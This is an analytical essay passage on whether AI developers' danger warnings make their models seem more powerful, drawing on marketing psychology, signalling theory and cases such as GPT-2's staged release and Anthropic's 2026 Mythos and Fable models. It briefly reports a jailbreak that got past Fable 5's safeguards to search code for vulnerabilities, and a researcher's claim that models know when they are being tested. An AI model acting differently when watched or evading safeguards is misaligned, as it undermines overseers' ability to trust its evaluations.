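An unpleasant picture next to an advertisement can also make a product seem more effective. Saint Clair and Cunha (2024), in *When Learning Negative Brand Associations Leads to Positive Evaluations of Effectiveness*, showed 75 students magazine pages that paired one brand with pictures such as rats and garbage and another with pictures such as puppies and a beach. The students then chose between vitamins from the two brands. Among students who had first unscrambled sentences about health, 44 percent chose the brand paired with unpleasant pictures, compared with 22 percent of the other students. Saint Clair and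 Cunha think the health words made students consider how well a vitamin would work, and that people associate useful things with unpleasant ones because many things that are good for them, such as medicine and study, are unpleasant.

In a second study, they directly asked 124 students for either the more "effective" or the more "favorable" vitamin. Asking about effectiveness made the unpleasant brand more popular only among students who agreed fairly strongly that the most useful activities are sometimes the least enjoyable. In the other three studies, each person saw only one brand, with either pleasant or unpleasant pictures. The "appeal" columns in the table group the vitamin question about favorability with the ads that called an app "user-friendly".

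| Product and measure | Pleasant, appeal | Pleasant, effectiveness | Unpleasant, appeal | Unpleasant, effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamins, chose the brand over an unfamiliar one | 68.1% | 21.0% | 43.9% | 78.9% |
| Entertainment app, interest from 0 to 100 | 70.5 | 59.5 | 51.5 | 60.4 |
| News app on Facebook, share of views with a click | 0.26% | 0.09% | 0.08% | 0.19% |

The two apps are closer to AI than the vitamin is, but their results are weaker. When the ads called the entertainment app effective, people were about equally interested whichever pictures they saw, so the unpleasant pictures no longer reduced interest but didn't increase it either. The news app's four ads had 42,863 views in total. If each ad had an equal share, the percentages amount to fewer than 70 clicks. The cheerful ad that called the app user-friendly also did at least as well as the gloomy ad that called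 it effective.

These results show a loose mental association, not a judgement about strength, because a picture of a rat gives no information about what an app can do. But they suggest the buyer's purpose matters. A warning might help sell a tool for finding flaws in code, because an engineer choosing one is thinking about effectiveness. The same warning might put off someone choosing a chatbot for companionship, who probably wants it to be pleasant.

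### Flaws that imply a virtue

Strength inference resembles how people read ordinary advertisements that admit a flaw. If a restaurant says it is small, readers may conclude that it is cosy. Cornelia Pechmann studied flaws of this kind in 1992, and *When Small Means Comfortable* (2003) examined how admitting them persuades. Ads that admitted a flaw made the advertiser more credible. When the flaw was logically connected to a virtue, readers also judged the product better on that virtue, especially if they had enough time to think about the ad. This conclusion about the virtue, rather than the gain in credibility, changed their attitude to the product.

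Steinhart and colleagues' experiments on side effects suggested that a warning helps sell a product by building trust. The restaurant ads seem to work differently, because readers infer something good about the product from the flaw itself. An AI warning might work in either way. If a company admits that its model invents legal cases, readers may trust the company more, but they have no reason to think the model is powerful. If it reports that the model can take over a corporate network, readers can conclude that the model understands networks, whether or not they like the company's candour.

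### Wanting what is forbidden

A warning can also make people want a product more without raising their opinion of it. Psychologists call this the forbidden-fruit effect and usually explain it by reactance, the urge to do something because one's freedom to do it is under threat. When a warning puts people off instead, they call it the tainted-fruit effect.

Brad Bushman and Angela Stack tested the two ideas on violent television in 1996, in three experiments that Wren summarizes in *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit*. Warning labels increased interest in violent programmes, especially when the warning came from the US Surgeon General. People who scored high on a test of reactance were especially keen on the labelled programmes. In the third experiment, a label that said a film contained some violence attracted less interest than one that also advised viewer discretion. Both labels gave the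 same information about the film, so viewers could not have learned more about its quality from the second.

In *Effects of Warning and Information Labels on Consumption*, Bushman (1998) measured desire, choice and perceived quality separately. He offered 360 students three kinds of cream cheese. One group saw the fat content, another saw the fat content and a Surgeon General's warning about heart disease, and a third saw no label. Students who saw the warning wanted the full-fat cheese slightly more than those who saw only the fat content, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Students who saw either label chose lower-fat cheese than those who saw no label. The labels made no significant difference to how students rated the cheese's quality after tasting it.

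Students who saw the warning wanted the fatty cheese no more than those who saw no label. Bushman concludes that the warning increased desire for the cheese, but it would be fairer to say that information about fat reduced desire and the warning cancelled that reduction. The ratings are also a limited test of whether a warning changes perceived quality, because the students had just eaten the cheese and could judge it for themselves.

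Age seems to matter as well. Gosselt et al. (2012), in *Litmus Test of the Forbidden Fruit Effect*, cite a review which found that high age ratings and content warnings attract children from 8 to 17 but may put younger children off. Decock and Van Looy (2011), in *Forbidden or Promising Fruit?*, tested another explanation, that players use a label such as "violence" to find content they enjoy. They had 41 gamers choose repeatedly between covers of invented video games. Labels attracted the 20 minors but had no reliable effect on the 21 adults. They took this as evidence for the forbidden fruit effect, since an 18+ label forbids nothing to an adult. Yet a violence label, which describes a game without barring anyone from playing it, attracted the minors about as much as an age limit did. Making a label more alarming also did not make it more attractive. Across all the players, an invented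 extreme label with a skull and crossbones made a game no more popular than having no label did.

People who beg for access to a withheld AI model may be acting on reactance, on a belief that it is powerful, or on both. One of Gershon and colleagues' studies suggests a way to distinguish these motives. They asked 606 people to imagine spraining an ankle in a foreign country where the local drugstore sold two treatments, only one of which was legal in the United States. Eleven percent chose the treatment that was illegal at home. When the instructions said that relieving the pain was the top priority, 20 percent did, though most people still chose the legal one. Participants could choose either treatment, so reactance doesn't explain why prioritizing pain relief would make the illegal one more attractive, but a belief that it is stronger does.

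### Experiments with AI

No published experiment appears to have given two groups the same description of an AI system, told only one group about a danger, and asked both how capable the system is. Several have come close, but each either varied something other than danger or measured something other than capability.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people. According to the University of Zurich, some participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, while others read about its present harms or benefits. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about present harms. The study was about worry, and people can worry about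 AI without being impressed by it.

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes a similar experiment, in which 1,200 Americans either read one of three articles about the danger or served as a control group. It asked about perceived risk and support for regulation. Asking about capability would not have shown whether readers infer power from danger, because all three articles said outright that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems might become very powerful. Much real coverage of AI risk makes similar claims.

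*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that talk of extinction moves the public. In message tests with 1,063 people, risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. But a message that doesn't mobilize people could still make them think well of the technology.

Other researchers varied how they described or presented the AI. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), users' ratings of language models reflected what they had been led to expect more than how the models performed. This resembles the eyelash and teeth studies, in which people judged the same result differently. A description can therefore change how capable an AI system seems, though the descriptions in this study concerned capability and not danger. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*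 (2026) found that describing AI in more human terms had at most modest immediate effects on opinion, so a single article may not change much.

However, an AI system can seem riskier without seeming more powerful. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) reports an experiment in which 360 people made decisions about charitable giving after talking to chatbots that expressed different personalities. People judged the pessimistic chatbots to be riskier and less competent, but gave marginally more money after talking to them. Their behavior didn't match their opinion of the chatbot, much as with the cream cheese. The pessimism was in the chatbot's manner of speaking, though, which is quite different from a developer's report that its model is dangerous.

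*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a common pattern that Alhakami and Slovic reported in 1994: people who think a technology is risky also tend to think it less beneficial. If a general dislike affects every judgement about AI, warnings should make it seem worse in all respects. However, an AI can be powerful without being beneficial. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) asked 119 experts and 1,100 members of the public about possible futures, including one in which AI "decides about our death". An AI with that role would have enormous power, but few people would call it a benefit.

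*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) tested the reverse, whether people find an AI system more threatening when they think of it as autonomous or sentient. If they do, a consistent reasoner who learns that a system is threatening should also think it more likely to be autonomous. But people don't always reason consistently, so such a result would not show that they infer power from danger.

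A direct test could use the design of the Stava studies. Researchers would describe the same model to four groups, adding a danger finding, a restriction on access, both or neither. They would then ask separately how powerful the model seems, how useful it would be and how much people want to try it. If the danger finding alone raised perceived power, the critics would be right that danger itself makes a model seem powerful. If only the restriction did, withholding a model would advertise its power better than reporting its dangers. If people wanted the model more but didn't think it was more powerful, the forbidden fruit effect would be the more likely explanation.

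### From painkillers to AI models

Until someone runs such a test, the case for strength inference in AI rests mainly on evidence from medicines and cosmetics. AI fits the inference better in one respect. A painkiller's benefit and its side effects are different things, and people have to assume that both come from its potency. When a model can find flaws in software, the same ability can help a browser's maker repair the browser or help a criminal break in. A specific report of that ability already describes a useful skill, so readers hardly need to infer one. They would still have to infer that a model skilled at hacking is also skilled at accounting or medicine, and no experiment on painkillers shows that people would go that far.

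The comparison is weaker because different parties impose the restrictions. Stava's participants were thinking about a government that decides what the public may buy. An AI developer usually restricts its own model and has an interest in seeming powerful, so a sceptic could attribute the restriction to marketing. Gershon and colleagues leave other kinds of limited access, such as prescriptions and age limits, to future research. People also have long experience of pharmacies and liquor shops, where restricted products are often stronger. They have seen very few withheld AI models and may not have formed any belief about what withholding means.

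The effect of a warning should also depend on what else people know about the model. The difference between legal and illegal Stava disappeared when people read how potent it was compared with a typical illegal painkiller. Figures alone may not be enough, since people who knew the exact loss of body fat still judged the illegal drug more favourably. Gershon and colleagues think the comparison explains the result. An engineer who knows how several models scored on the same benchmark has such a comparison, so a warning should add little to her estimate. A newspaper reader who knows only that a company considers its model too dangerous to release has no such figures, and is more likely to judge the model by the restriction.

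## What does a warning cost the company that gives it?

A reader who judges a model by the company's decision to restrict it usually assumes that the company would not have accepted the loss without a serious reason. Whether this is safe to assume depends on how much the same decision would have cost a developer with a mediocre model.

### Which costs inform

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence considered an employer who can't tell how productive job applicants are but can see how much education they have. Education takes money, time and effort. Spence's "critical assumption" was that productive applicants need less of these than unproductive ones to get the same education, just as a warranty costs a dealer less on a sound car than on a bad one.

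In his example, unproductive workers are worth 1 to the employer and productive workers are worth 2. A unit of education costs an unproductive worker 1 and a productive worker 0.5, and it adds nothing to what either can do. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. An unproductive worker would have to spend 1.5 to raise his wage by 1, so he doesn't bother. A productive worker spends only 0.75 for the same raise, so she studies. The employer then finds that the educated workers are indeed the productive ones and has no reason to change the wages. Any required amount of education *y\** will do this if

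$$1<y^*<2$$

With a lower requirement, everyone would study, and with a higher one, nobody would. If education cost both groups the same, no requirement could separate them.

Signalling can leave all the productive workers worse off. If 40 percent of workers are unproductive and nobody can signal, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.6. With signalling, the productive workers earn 2 but spend 0.75 on education, which leaves them 1.25. Each of them still studies because being taken for unproductive would leave them with even less.

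A warning that costs every developer the same can still distinguish strong developers from weak ones if the strong gain more from being believed. Suppose any developer that gives a warning attracts regulation costing it 5. Being thought to have a strong model is worth 10 to a developer that has one, because its new customers stay, but only 3 to a developer with a weak model, because its customers leave after trying it. Only the strong developer will then warn. The regulation separates the two only because their gains differ. If being believed were worth 10 to both, both would warn, and if it were worth 3 to both, neither would.

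Spence also points out that the cost of a signal can depend on one ability and not on another. Finishing a marathon is easier for fit people, so it is good evidence of fitness but not of accounting skill. Likewise, a company's sacrifice may show that it cares about safety without showing that its model is powerful.

### A model of a false warning

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to warn the public that its model has a dangerous ability. If the audience believes the warning, the developer gains *V*. It also loses *r* through regulation and reduced goodwill, whether or not the model has the ability. If it stays silent, it gains and loses nothing. If the model lacks the ability and the developer warns anyway, someone exposes the false warning with probability *p*, and the developer then forfeits *V* and loses a further *L*. Nobody refutes a true warning.

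A strong developer gets *V* − *r*, so it gives the warning whenever *r* is less than *V*. A weak developer expects

$$(1-p)V-r-pL$$

It stays silent when this is below zero, which means when

$$p>\frac{V-r}{V+L}$$

With *V* = 10 and *L* = 4, if a warning costs nothing, the chance of exposure must be above 0.71 to deter the weak developer from giving a false one. If the warning costs every developer 4, a chance above 0.43 is enough. At a chance of 0.5, the weak developer expects to gain 3 from a false warning that costs nothing, so it gives one. The cost of 4 turns that gain into an expected loss of 1, so the weak developer says nothing, while the strong one still gains 6 from its warning.

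A shared cost reduces the need for checking but can't eliminate it. If nobody exposed false warnings, both developers would warn if the cost were below 10 and stay silent if it were above 10.

| Value of being believed (*V*) | Penalty if exposed (*L*) | Shared cost (*r*) | Chance of exposure needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 4 | 9 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | 0.60 |
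| 10 | 20 | 4 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 4 | 4 | 0.92 |

In the third row, a heavy shared cost looks like an excellent filter, but that result depends on nobody refuting a true warning. With *r* = 9, the strong developer gains only 1. If there were even a 10 percent chance that a botched check would discredit its true warning, it would expect to lose 0.4 by warning and would stay silent too.

The penalty *L* could include fines, lawsuits and public disbelief of the company's next announcement. Spence left reputation out of his model because there are many job applicants and each appears only rarely. A handful of AI developers make announcements every few months, so they have more to lose from a lie. But it is unclear how likely a lie is to be exposed, since outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in Anthropic's June 2026 system card, according to Simula's *CAISS analysis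 of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

The last row is perhaps the most relevant to companies that hope to go public at a valuation of around a trillion dollars. When the prize is very large, ordinary costs and penalties hardly matter. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) found the same difficulty when the United States wants to convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that an aggressive government could accept the sacrifices needed to appear restrained if it expected the AI to give it overwhelming power later.

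They also point out that the sender may change after giving the signal. They mean changes in a government's personnel and aims, but a developer's models also change, and much faster. A developer whose model can't yet break into a bank may expect its next model to be able to. If the developer claims the ability now, the claim may be true by the time anyone checks, which makes the bluff less risky.

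### Why withholding can work backwards

The cost *r* was the same for both developers, but a company that withholds a model loses sales, and it loses more if the model is strong.

Suppose a strong developer gives up 5 by withholding its model and a weak one gives up only 1, with no other costs. The strong developer still gains 5 from the warning. The weak developer stays silent only if the chance of exposure is above 0.64. If withholding cost both developers 5, that threshold would be 0.36. At a chance of 0.5, the weak developer expects to gain 2 by announcing that its mediocre model is too dangerous to sell. An audience that assumes the model is brilliant will greatly overestimate the sales this developer gave up.

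Similarly, a restaurant that closes on Saturdays to seem exclusive loses far more business if it is usually full that day than if it is usually empty.

If nobody checked, the weak developer would gain 9 from withholding its model, and the strong one only 5. If the strong model could have earned 12, the strong developer would release it, and only the weak one would withhold. An audience that worked this out would take withholding as a sign of weakness and stop rewarding it.

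The same problem affects any penalty that consists of lost sales, such as an order to take a model off the market. A fixed cost, such as an expensive licence, is more likely to screen out weak developers, because those with little revenue may be unable to afford it. Even then, the licence may only separate rich developers from poor ones.

Anthropic gave stronger evidence of Claude Mythos Preview's power by sharing it with selected partners than it would have by only withholding it. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that on 7 April 2026 the company published a 244-page system card for the model, which it did not intend to release to the public. It gave selected technology partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could use the model for defence before others had anything similar. Those partners would have noticed if the model couldn't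 find security flaws. A weak developer could have copied the announcement, but it would have had no impressive model to share.

The sales that Anthropic gave up are probably weaker evidence of what Mythos Preview could do than the partners' access is. In June, Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model that anyone could buy. Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5* describes Fable 5 as building directly on Mythos Preview's groundwork, with new safeguards to block dangerous answers. Anthropic had therefore delayed broad sales of this kind of model by only about two months, and it could keep selling its older models in the meantime.

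### Four kinds of cost

Economists and political scientists have also asked whether it matters when and how the sender bears the cost. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorts costs by whether the sender bears them now or later, and by whether they depend on what it does next. When the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost, which it can't recover, and the upkeep over the following years is an installment cost. A public promise ties the sender's hands by imposing a cost only if the sender breaks it. A reducible cost is one that the sender bears now and recovers if it follows through. Quek's example is someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed.

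In a 2023 report, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied these four kinds to AI. The last column of the table extends them to danger warnings.

| Kind of cost | CSET's examples | What it could mean for a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Public commitments to test and evaluate models | A promise not to release the model until outsiders approve it |
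| Sunk | Licensing and registration requirements, testing facilities | The money already spent on a long safety evaluation |
| Installment | Continuing verification, accounting for the use of AI chips | Sales lost each month while the company withholds the model |
| Reducible | Investment in more interpretable models | Safeguards that the company can recoup by selling the model later |

CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer a loss if it backs down or breaks its word. This definition fits tied hands well but sunk costs poorly, because the sender has already lost that money whether or not it keeps its word.

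One of the three case studies in CSET's report covers the release of large language models, including OpenAI's publication of a system card with GPT-4 and Anthropic's decision to delay the release of its first Claude chatbot. The report is about how companies and governments can make their *intentions* credible, and the delay is reasonable evidence of intention, because a company that cared only about revenue would have been less willing to lose several months of it. But the delay is little evidence of how good Claude was, because a company with a worse chatbot would have lost less by waiting. A system card full of embarrassing failures is also little evidence of a model's power, since a weak model can produce plenty of them.

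CSET also warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments. An official will give a signal too much weight if they see a painful sacrifice in what the company considers a modest marketing expense.

Quek tested the four kinds in experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Everyone read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each person learned about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

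| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Low sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made the threat no more credible than a free one. Ratings fell slightly in each case, but not by a statistically significant amount. High sunk and tied-hands costs did raise credibility. A high installment cost made the threat more credible than a low one did, but not significantly more credible than no cost. Only reducible costs raised credibility whether they were low or high, perhaps because people could see why X would want its money back.

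Quek suggests that a small cost may fail to make a signal credible because it shows that the sender was unwilling to bear a larger one. If this applies to AI, a company that predicts catastrophe but takes only a minor precaution may gain no credibility from the precaution. The discount on installment costs also makes warnings less credible when their main cost is future regulation.

The experiments only loosely resemble AI warnings, however, because they concerned a country's resolve to do something, whereas a warning about a model is a claim about what the model can do. Wording also seems to have mattered a great deal. A threat that cost nothing scored from 3.11 to 4.45, depending on how Quek described the absence of a cost, and this range is larger than the gain from a high cost for every kind of cost except reducible ones. In his earlier experiments, in which people played a game for money,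 receivers gave way to a threat about half the time, with or without a sunk cost. Many people may therefore believe a warning that has cost the company nothing.

### One warning, two audiences

A company's warning reaches investors and regulators at the same time. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) points out that the same public signal can mean different things to AI workers, competitors, consumers and regulators. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) showed that adding a second audience can make a free, uncheckable claim either more credible or less.

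In the model, a sender knows which of two possibilities is true and makes a claim about it to two audiences, each of which then acts on what it believes. The sender's payoff is the sum of what it gets from both. A private claim to one audience is credible only if the sender would rather have that audience believe the truth, whichever possibility is true. For a public claim to be credible, the sender's total payoff must be higher when both audiences believe the truth, but its payoff from each one need not be.

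Suppose investors pay more for a strong developer and regulators restrict one. Alone with investors, every developer would claim to be strong. Alone with regulators, every developer would claim to be harmless. Neither audience would learn anything. Now suppose a developer has to make one announcement that both will hear, with these invented payoffs:

| | Gain from investors if thought strong | Loss from regulators if thought strong | Total |
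|---|---|---|---|
| Strong developer | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| Weak developer | 3 | 4 | −1 |

A strong developer wants the world to think it is strong and a weak one doesn't, so both tell the truth. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. One of their examples is a firm that wants a high credit rating from bond raters and low wage demands from a union. In private, it has reason to exaggerate its profits to the raters and understate them to the union, so a public statement may be more honest than either private one.

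But the example works only because the weak developer gains less from investors. If it also gained 6, every developer would claim to be strong. If regulation cost both of them 8, every developer would deny being strong. This is Spence's condition again, so a regulator in the audience doesn't by itself make a warning credible.

The second audience can also lead a developer to lie when it would have told the truth in private. Suppose regulators help developers contain dangerous models and leave the makers of harmless ones alone, so that any developer gains 2 when regulators know the truth. A confidential report would then be credible. If investors could read it too, a weak developer might gain 6 from them by claiming a dangerous ability, and would give up the 2 to do so. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, and compare it to a letter of recommendation that is less honest because its subject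 will read it. If the weak developer could gain only 1 from investors, it would still tell the truth in public. The regulators' presence would then keep it honest with investors, which Farrell and Gibbons call one-sided discipline.

Regulators might therefore get more reliable information about a danger by asking the developer confidentially, before it issues a press release. This holds only if the developer wants them to know the truth, and a developer that expects a ban has a reason to play down the danger in private.

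Anthropic had such a reason on June 12, 2026, when the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and a related, more restricted model, Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for everyone. According to *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (Siddiqui, 2026), the order followed the discovery of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, that let users search code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor and that competing models such as GPT-5.5 had it too.

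In April the company had stressed how unusual its model's hacking abilities were, but in June it described this finding as ordinary. The two statements are compatible, because the June reply concerned one narrow technique. Still, the theory would predict this change of emphasis when regulators suddenly matter more than investors. Any developer facing such an order would want to play down the danger, so an outsider could learn little from the reply without checking it.

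Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, thinks public statements generally understate what people in the industry believe. In his resignation post, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed at length in Turkish, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully to sound sensible in the press but admit their fears in private. If he is right, marketing to investors is a poor explanation of those fears, because no investor hears them. This doesn't rule out other motives, since colleagues are an audience too and people like to believe their work is important. Outsiders also know about the private conversations only because Coxon described them in public.

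In Farrell and Gibbons's model, a sender who would be honest with each audience privately would also be honest with both together. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, found that this can fail when there are three types of sender instead of two. The result may therefore not hold for AI developers, who differ by more than two levels of strength. In a laboratory experiment, Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, found that people communicated differently when there was a second audience, and that more information got through in games where the theory allowed honesty.

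### Are warnings too expensive to be marketing?

In September 2026 the newsletter Big Technology argued that warnings of extinction hurt AI companies far too much to be marketing. It wrote, "If it's a marketing attempt, it's a massive failure." AI is already unpopular in the United States, and politicians had responded to the latest warnings from Anthropic's researchers by calling for hearings and pauses. The companies also needed to grow faster to justify their valuations and go public. Big Technology did accept that such warnings might make a product sound too powerful not to buy.

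The harm a warning does to a company is some evidence that the company didn't intend it as marketing, since few marketing departments would choose a campaign that leads to congressional hearings shortly before a stock market listing. But marketing campaigns can fail, so judging intent requires knowing what consequences the company expected when it spoke. Executives who signed the extinction statement in 2023 may have expected much milder ones. A company may also have a reason to give warnings even if the industry as a whole would be better off without them. In Spence's signaling model, productive workers would be better off if nobody could signal, but each of them still has a reason to study.

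Sceptics can also reply that the costs arrive late, fall on rivals too, or come back to the company as profit.

Investors can respond to a warning within weeks, while a law may take years or never pass. If a law that would cost the developer 4 has only a one in four chance of passing, the expected cost is 1. In the model above, this raises the chance of exposure needed to deter a weak developer from 0.43 back to 0.64. Quek's results suggest that audiences also give little weight to costs that the sender will pay later. The June order weakens this argument somewhat, because the government acted within days of Fable 5's launch.

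A general pause on building data centres would hit every large developer, so none would fall far behind the others by provoking it. A developer also bears only the extra risk that its own warning adds, so a warning can cost it little even if the regulation itself would be ruinous. Suppose a law would cost the developer 40, four times what it could gain from being believed. If other people's warnings have already made the chance of the law 30 percent, and the developer's warning raises it to 31 percent, the expected cost of that warning is only 0.4.

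The June order is again an exception, because it took Anthropic's best models off the market while its rivals kept selling theirs. Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals* quotes the company's objection to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The order shows that an AI company can suffer sudden losses that its rivals escape, but the government was reacting to the jailbreak, and nobody has shown that Anthropic's earlier warnings led to the order.

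Mint reports that Mythos Preview drew sustained attention from Wall Street and government officials in April. Companies pay advertisers a great deal for attention, though it isn't revenue. Of the three replies, the one that a warning repays its cost seems the most plausible, but repayment doesn't always make a warning less informative. The reducible costs that Quek's participants found so credible are ones the sender can recover. If a developer recovers its losses only when banks try the model, find that it works and pay for it, a weak developer can't recover them, so the cost distinguishes strong developers from weak ones. If headlines are enough to bring in investors, a weak developer can recover its losses too, and the cost no longer distinguishes them.

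Big Technology is probably right that the companies didn't plan the September warnings as advertising. But individual researchers gave those warnings, and most of the cost fell on their employers. We can learn very little about speakers from costs that fall on someone else, so it is more useful to look at what the researchers themselves gave up.

### What an employee's sacrifice proves

Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months. Employees there must stay for six months before they own any of their stock, so he left with none. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, an Axios interview. Mills contrasts him with researchers who resigned over safety from other companies, particularly Google, after working there for years and presumably after they owned their stock.

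The timing is good evidence that he was sincere. Someone who only wanted attention could have waited two months, kept the shares and then published the same post. A sincere person loses less overall by leaving early than an insincere one, because he also escapes two more months of work that he thinks could help kill everyone. This meets Spence's condition, with sincerity in place of productivity.

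Coxon may still benefit financially from his warning, because he holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, and a general belief that AI is immensely powerful could raise its value. But he also accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and suggested that a temporary pause on improving models might be necessary, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. A pause would be unlikely to help OpenAI's shareholders. His post had more than 115 million views within a day or so, and Big Technology observes that people who speak out against AI companies can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with lobby groups. These rewards make his sacrifice smaller than it looks, but he could have had most of them in November as well.

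His resignation still isn't a costly signal from Anthropic, because the company didn't choose it and presumably didn't want it. As Rosenstock notes, companies can't choose which of their visible actions and outputs others treat as signals, and people sometimes assume an intention where there is none.

Resigning also doesn't show that Anthropic's models are powerful, because researchers at a company with mediocre models can be equally frightened and willing to resign. Their shares are worth less, so they lose less by leaving, just as a company loses less by withholding a weaker product.

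Coxon's opinion may still be some evidence of capability, because he spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic and saw things that outsiders can't. Its value depends on what he saw and how well he judged it, and giving up shares doesn't change either. Agreement from colleagues also depends on what they saw and how well they judged it. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger's reply makes it more likely that people inside Anthropic really hold these fears, but because the two men worked at the same company, it isn't independent evidence of what the models can do.

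Some of what Coxon told Mills is more specific. He said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to race would lead to. He also said that the models know when researchers are testing them, and that this had become "just a daily fact" of the work. Other researchers can investigate that claim about the models, and its truth would be the same if he had waited two months and kept his shares.

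## Can outsiders check a warning?

Outsiders usually need the model itself, or a detailed account of what it did, to investigate a claim about it. A danger warning gives more people a reason to investigate than a boast does. People can safely ignore a company's claim that its assistant writes beautifully, but if a company says its model can break into web browsers, then browser makers, banks and governments need to know whether they are at risk.

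The same warning also gives the company a respectable reason to keep the model and its details secret. A company looks responsible when it withholds a model it says is dangerous, but it would look ridiculous if it boasted of a brilliant assistant and let nobody try it. This secrecy helps a weak developer bluff, since only a high enough chance of exposure deters it from giving a false warning.

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, each on the grounds that the model was dangerous. Outsiders still tested parts of both warnings.

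### What OpenAI claimed and withheld

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the web. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) claimed that the model wrote coherent paragraphs and had broken records on many language tests. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, GPT-2 scored 63.24 percent, against a previous record of 59.23 percent and more than 95 percent for people. The announcement also reported that only about half of the model's attempts were reasonable even on familiar subjects, and that it sometimes described fires burning under water.

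OpenAI warned that people might misuse such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It therefore withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), along with the training data and the training code. It published a technical paper, some sample texts and a much smaller version of the model.

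At first, outsiders had to judge the full model largely by samples that OpenAI had picked. These samples still had some value as evidence. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), which discusses the accusation that the company was generating hype, was written by a former OpenAI intern who had once searched an earlier system's output for a single plausible sentence. GPT-2's story about English-speaking unicorns left the former intern "pretty shocked". An expert could see from such a sample that something had improved, but had to take OpenAI's word for how often the model wrote that well.

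### Two students and $50,000

OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that some researchers could reproduce its work, but said that withholding the model would limit how many could and allow time for discussion. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a newsletter article from that year, called replication impossible without OpenAI's code and training details, but also reported that two students had done it.

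The students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, were taking master's degrees at Brown University and had never worked on language models. *OpenGPT-2*, which they published with colleagues in August 2019, describes how they adapted the code of a similar model called Grover and collected their own text by following links from Reddit, as OpenAI had. They had to guess how OpenAI had cleaned its data, and they tried several times to reach the GPT-2 team without success. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000, which Google covered. On most of the datasets they tried, their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's. They then put the model online for anyone to use.

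Outsiders needed neither OpenAI's permission nor its help to build a model of the same size and design as OpenAI's. If their model had produced gibberish, critics would have had good evidence that OpenAI had exaggerated, although OpenAI could have blamed the details the outsiders were missing.

Their success supported OpenAI's claim about capability but weakened the case for withholding the model, because a propagandist with $50,000 could presumably have done the same. It also undermined the idea that nobody else could make such a model. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. In February, an investor could have correctly taken the withholding as a sign that the model was good, but not as a sign that OpenAI would still be far ahead of everyone else six months later.

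A warning can discourage even outsiders who don't depend on the company from publishing a copy of its model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) mentions that Connor Leahy of the Technical University of Munich intended to publish his own copy of GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. If people who replicate a model believe the warning about it, they have the same reason to withhold their copy as the company has to withhold the original.

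### Was GPT-2 dangerous?

OpenAI released the four sizes of GPT-2 one at a time: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. From then on, anyone could download the full model and measure what it could do, which left little room for dispute.

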